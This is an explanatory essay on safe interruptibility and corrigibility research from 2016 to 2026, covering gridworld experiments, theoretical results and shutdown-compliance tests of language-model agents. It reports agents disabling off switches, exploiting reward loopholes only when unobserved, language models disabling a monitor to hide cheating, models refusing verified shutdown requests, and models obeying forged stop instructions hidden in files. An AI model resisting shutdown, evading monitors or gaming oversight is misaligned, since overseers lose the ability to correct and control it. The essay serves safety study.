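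In *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I*, Popular Science reported that the machine "would need to be tricked" into thinking that it had decided to stop. The paper's wording encourages this reading by describing the interrupted agent as seeming to "decide" by itself. But Q-learning cannot be tricked in this way, because it updates its value estimate for whichever action was taken and has no beliefs about who chose it.

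The talk of superintelligence is harder to blame on reporters. Newsweek opened with Bostrom's warnings and concluded that the methods "could one day save the world", which is far out of proportion to a result about Q-values. But Orseau and Armstrong had themselves cited Bostrom and offered their universal agent as a counterexample to his worry, and Armstrong worked at the institute Bostrom had founded. Apart from its headline, Gizmodo's *Google Doesn’t Want to Accidentally Make Skynet* had the best tone. It said the paper "doesn't get nearly so apocalyptic" and keeps to simple examples such as robots at work.

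### The corrections

In its 12 June newsletter, MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic" and listed seven outlets, including Business Insider, Newsweek, Motherboard, Gizmodo and Computerworld. It didn't say which of them had exaggerated.

"Big red button" nevertheless stuck as a name for the problem. *The “big red button” is too late*, a 2018 paper, objected that such a device is meant to act only once a system has in effect "gone rogue", when it may be too late to help. This is a good criticism of an emergency switch, but it applies less to the rover, whose trainers routinely interrupt it long before it could do any damage.

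The most substantial correction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. In *Interruptibility*, a wiki page last edited in February 2017, he complained of "uninformed media coverage" and denied that *Safely Interruptible Agents* had solved the general problem of keeping an AI from preventing its own shutdown. He classed interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. He thought it suited agents that repeat whatever worked last time and avoid whatever didn't, but did not cover an agent that pursues some future outcome and realizes that it must keep running to bring it about.

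### Does foresight defeat the method?

Yudkowsky's main argument was that interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption. An AI that foresees its first shutdown has never been interrupted, so the method has not yet had any effect on it. Omohundro's chess robot is in the same position, because it resists being switched off without ever having experienced it.

The argument rests partly on a description of the method that doesn't match the paper. In Yudkowsky's summary, the agent updates after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected beforehand. That is much closer to Armstrong's older compensatory rewards. Orseau and Armstrong don't change the rewards. In their two-state example, when someone forces the agent to take b in s₂, Q-learning revises its estimate for b towards the true value, 1. If the agent instead credited that step with what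 it had expected before the interruption, it would revise the estimate towards 2, the value of a, and could no longer tell which action is better there. Yudkowsky's summary fits Safe Sarsa a little better, because Safe Sarsa values the step before an interruption as though the agent had continued to follow its own policy.

Q-learning and Sarsa have no foresight. They keep a table of estimates and can't anticipate an event that has never affected it, so the objection is true of them but raises no problem. The universal agent plans ahead using a model of its whole environment, and it can learn to predict button presses if they follow a pattern. It still has no reason to prevent them, because it calculates a plan's value by assuming that its own policy will choose every later action. It therefore treats a press as just another observation. The agent makes this assumption from the first step,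 before anyone has interrupted it, so Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that the method works only after the fact.

His worry still applies in another form, because the agent's indifference depends on whether the button belongs to the agent or to its environment. Orseau and Armstrong specify that I and θ are "part of the agent and not of the environment". Suppose instead that the off switch cuts the power, and that no reward arrives while the power is off. The loss of reward is then part of the environment, and an agent that models its environment well will plan to avoid it, perhaps by keeping away from the person near the plug. The agent in the paper's Theorem 8, which counts interruptions in its plans, also stays away from the state where people can interrupt it. So a planner that learned to predict its own future behaviour from experience, instead of assuming that it would always be free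 to act, would have the incentive that Orseau and Armstrong set out to remove.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that an AI able to examine its own code would have no reason to want to keep the interruptibility code. Popular Science had made a similar but distinct prediction in 2016, that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably read the study and remove the interruption policy. Yudkowsky's version is the right one for the paper's agent, which plans as if the code will never take effect and so gains nothing by either keeping or deleting it. The agent would delete the code to free a little memory, for example, but not to escape control. This is still a problem, because a safety mechanism that an agent would give up for any small gain is unlikely to last long if the agent keeps improving itself.

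### Measured against corrigibility

"Safely Interruptible Agents" addresses part of a larger problem, for which Soares and colleagues set out four conditions in 2015. The paper makes the most progress on the first, that an agent tolerate correction. Once a safely interruptible agent has learned its task, it has no incentive to go out of its way to stop people from overriding its actions. But the condition also requires an agent to tolerate attempts to alter it, and the paper has no result about that.

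Safe interruptibility does less to prevent manipulation and deception. The agent has nothing to gain by talking its operators into or out of pressing the button, but it may still deceive them for other reasons. For example, if a delivery robot is rewarded when a customer confirms that a parcel has arrived, and it can get the confirmation by lying, safe interruptibility won't discourage the lie. Orseau and Armstrong set such cases aside by assuming that the designers chose the right reward.

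The agent doesn't meet the third condition, that it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. A dead button makes the agent no worse off by its own measure, so it won't spend even one step fixing it or telling anyone. How serious this is depends on what people want from the machine. An entry on corrigibility in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, treats rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as part of a stronger form of corrigibility rather than the basic specification, since people might prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown to one that eagerly helps. With a passive agent, someone else still has to check regularly that the button works.

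The paper also doesn't address the fourth condition, that people should still be able to correct the agent when it modifies itself or builds new systems. The framework treats the interruption scheme as a fixed part of the agent, so it can't represent an agent that rewrites the scheme. If the warehouse robot could build a second robot to help with the boxes, it would have no reason to give that robot a button.

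## Tests, extensions and later work on corrigibility, 2017 to 2026

Orseau and Armstrong's main results concern a single agent with a table of Q-values. From 2017, other researchers applied safe interruptibility to groups of agents, to neural networks and to learning rules that the 2016 paper did not cover. More recent work has mostly aimed at the larger goal of corrigibility.

### Several agents learning together

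El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes the wheel and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, since it loses less reward that way than by being stuck behind a braking car. Adam can still brake, but he is now too afraid to do so even when there is snow on the road.

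Giving each car its own Q-learning program wouldn't solve this. Q-learning removes the bias from interruptions to a car's own actions, but Adam's braking is part of the traffic that Bob's car learns from. The warehouse robot's rescues caused the same problem.

The 2016 definition doesn't suit groups either. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn side by side may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each learning step instead of the final policy. It sets two conditions, which must hold for every pattern of interruptions:

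- Some schedule of θ rising to 1 must still let the agents try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current Q-values, the state and the action, the next change to an agent's Q-values must not depend on θ.

This guarantee is weaker than the original. The agents may not end up with good policies, and if the group could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions may still influence which one it reaches.

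Agents can meet the second condition if they observe one another's actions. A "joint action learner" keeps a separate value for each combination of everyone's actions, so Bob's car would attribute the delay to Adam's braking. With Q-learning and enough exploration, such agents are dynamically safely interruptible. An "independent learner" records only its own action and fails the condition even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force the second agent to pick 1, which it currently prefers anyway. The first agent then earns something for picking 0 only if the second is not interrupted, explores and picks 0, which has probability (1 − θ)ε/2, so what the first agent learns about 0 depends on θ.

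The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to delete those steps from the data they learn from. This doesn't distort the odds of different results, because the interruption comes before the action and can't depend on its result. In Armstrong's example, the person stepped in only after seeing a bad outcome, so deleting whole episodes taught the agent to seek interruptions. Deleting interrupted steps still discards a lot of data. If three operators press their buttons at every step, and θ follows the time-based schedule with c′ = 1, only about one step in 2,600 is free of interruptions after a million steps.

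### The off-switch gridworld

El Mhamdi and colleagues expected a further difficulty with neural networks, which might overfit the states into which interruptions push an agent. Later in 2017 Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, including Orseau, designed a small grid representing a warehouse and tested two neural-network learners on it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step, for at most 100 steps. The direct route crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption. An agent that cares only about reward should take the longer route, because it loses about 100 points in an interrupted episode.

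Leike and colleagues trained each learner for one million steps with 20 random seeds. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, ignored the button and went straight to the goal, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted.

Rainbow's good behaviour depended on a small change to the code. When the interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", the code had to record "up" as the move Rainbow learned from. Had it recorded "left", the data would have shown that moving left sometimes leaves the agent stuck, and the interruption would have become part of the task. The team also switched off Rainbow's usual multi-step updates, because these make it partly on-policy. An engineer who used standard Rainbow could lose this behaviour without noticing.

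The result is a useful check on the theory but weak evidence about reliability. A2C was unstable, so the team dropped the worst quarter of the runs, and the published curves average only the remaining 15 seeds.

### The objective matters, not the on-policy label

Leike and colleagues explained their result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt showed in 2021 that this explanation fails. They added to the standard MDP a function that gives the probability that the agent executes each action, given its policy and the state. Orseau and Armstrong's mixture of the agent's own policy and the interruption policy is one such function. Others could represent a broken motor, a filter that blocks dangerous moves, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

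In an ordinary MDP, several ways of defining the best policy give the same answer. They come apart once something modifies the agent's actions, and an algorithm's response depends on which definition it satisfies in the limit:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa (their name for Safe Sarsa's approach) both converge to the solution of Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₓ Q(s′, x)], where R is the reward and E the average over possible next states. The modification appears nowhere in this equation.
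- Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary kind, avoids states where it expects modifications later, but ignores their effect on the action it is choosing now. In some tasks its equations have no solution.
- Evolution strategies, a form of policy search, score whole policies by total reward, so they adapt to modifications in any way that pays.

Virtual Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, yet they fall on opposite sides.

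Langlois and Everitt tested all four on simplified versions of two of the 2017 grids. In the second grid, a flask of whisky lies on the way to a pot of gold. Drinking it gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random, so the agent does better to walk round the flask. The table gives the behaviour each algorithm favoured after 100 million training steps.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
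|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm gets both right. An agent that plans as if it will always carry out its own choices has no reason to disable the switch, but for the same reason it doesn't mind losing control of its limbs. (Virtual Sarsa's record on the off switch was less steady than the table suggests, since individual runs swung between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.)

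A designer can get round this by choosing what to record. If the program logs the move the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If it logs the executed move at the off switch, the interruption stays hidden from the algorithm. Leike and colleagues had to make this choice for Rainbow. The learning rule can't determine which disturbances are legitimate corrections and which are damage, so someone has to decide in advance.

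A third experiment tested a supervisor who checks the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act in reality. A loophole gave a reward of 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, compared with 0 and 2 for doing the task as intended. If the simulated agent used the loophole, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa used the loophole everywhere and were caught every time. Empirical Sarsa chose to stay in simulation, where nobody was checking. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies did the task as intended in simulation and used the loophole in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

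These results also bear on policy search, which Orseau and Armstrong had left open. A method that uses only total reward can't distinguish reward lost to an interruption from reward lost to a bad decision, so designers would apparently have to change what the total measures.

### Changing the goal instead of the learning rule

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026, first released in October 2025) changes the agent's goal rather than its learning rule. Hudson objects that the 2016 approach needs an environment that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. Strictly, only the override has to stay outside the environment, since the agent may observe the button. Hudson wants a goal that works even for an agent that knows it can be shut down, the case that worried Yudkowsky.

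The transformation lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to disable a button. Each action's score is the total reward the agent predicts it would get under its original goal if it refused, whether or not it does refuse, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent maximizes only this immediate score, which it receives before the action takes effect.

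Suppose that going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 4 if it accepts, and that a detour to disable the button is worth 9. Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight and refusing. With a bonus of 1, the transformed goal gives 10 for going straight and refusing, 11 for going straight and accepting, and at most 10 for the detour, so the agent goes straight and accepts.

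Hudson's transformation is similar to Armstrong's utility indifference, and it makes the agent careless in some of the same ways. The agent chooses its actions as if it will refuse every shutdown, so it has no reason to prepare for one. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so. An extended version penalizes building other agents that resist correction, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents.

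In a gridworld test, the agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs in two versions of the grid, about as often as it was requested. With each of four alternatives, the rate was below 10%. The agents that had no option to refuse disabled the signal in most runs, which supports Hudson's case for offering that option.

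The comparison overstates the transformation's advantage, though. One alternative gave a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target, yet its agents accepted shutdown just 9% of the time. They had evidently not learned what their reward favoured, perhaps because every agent was first trained on examples of refusing shutdown. In a second experiment, with an agent that picks fruit, a large bonus for accepting updates did nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96% against 98% accepted), but worse when fruit was scarce (74% against 95%).

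Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using 64 programming tasks that nobody can pass honestly. The prompts told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal written into the prompt, the figure fell to 1%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop mainly shows that the models follow such an instruction. Hudson leaves it to future experiments to test whether training on the transformed goal would have the same effect.

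### An impossibility result for single rewards

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no agent that maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward can be fully corrigible in every environment. The proof adds three things to a task: an action that shuts the agent down and brings zero reward from then on, an action that permanently replaces the reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly rates as good. The agent won't shut down while it expects more than zero total reward from continuing. It will replace its reward whenever it can, because no other action yields as much, and it will pass through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward.

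Nayebi extends the result to the general environments that Orseau and Armstrong used for their universal agent. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes a sound reward and covers interruptions that override the agent from outside its environment. Nayebi instead makes shutdown and tampering ordinary moves in the game. Nayebi's result also doesn't apply to Hudson's agent, because that agent doesn't add up future rewards.

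The impossibility result follows mostly from its assumptions, since a reward maximizer offered a larger reward for tampering will tamper. To avoid it, Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. But the agent then maximizes a weighted sum of the five, which is again a single number. The design seems to escape the impossibility result because the off-switch game used to prove it corrigible has no rewiring action, not because there are five scores. Over many steps, choosing the weights well is enough for the guarantee only if the discount factor is below one half, so that a reward three steps away counts for less than an eighth of its value. A more far-sighted agent would also need limits on its later rewards.

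### Language-model agents

Developers train today's language-model agents largely with policy-gradient methods, which make behaviour more likely if it earned reward. The theorem about Q-learning doesn't cover these methods. One of them, A2C, learned to disable the switch in the gridworld. If developers cut some training episodes short and scored them as failures, a model could in principle learn to avoid whatever led to the interruption.

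Operators also usually interrupt language models in a different way. In Orseau and Armstrong's paper, the operator takes over the agent's actions, so the agent has no opportunity to disobey. A language model instead receives a message telling it to stop, and produces the next action itself. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models comply. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming and command-line tasks, and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its authorized operator. They ran a total of 63,000 tests on seven models.

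The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model, on the command-line tasks. These rates are low, but some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and often gave the unfinished job as their reason. The figure for the developer sessions somewhat overstates resistance, because in nearly a fifth of those failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

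When the agents could not check a shutdown request, non-compliance rose sharply in most cases. On the command-line tasks it reached 47.5% for Qwen and rose from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Obeying every such request carries some risk, since anyone who can get text into a model's input can write "stop". When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files the agents were reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen obeyed none.
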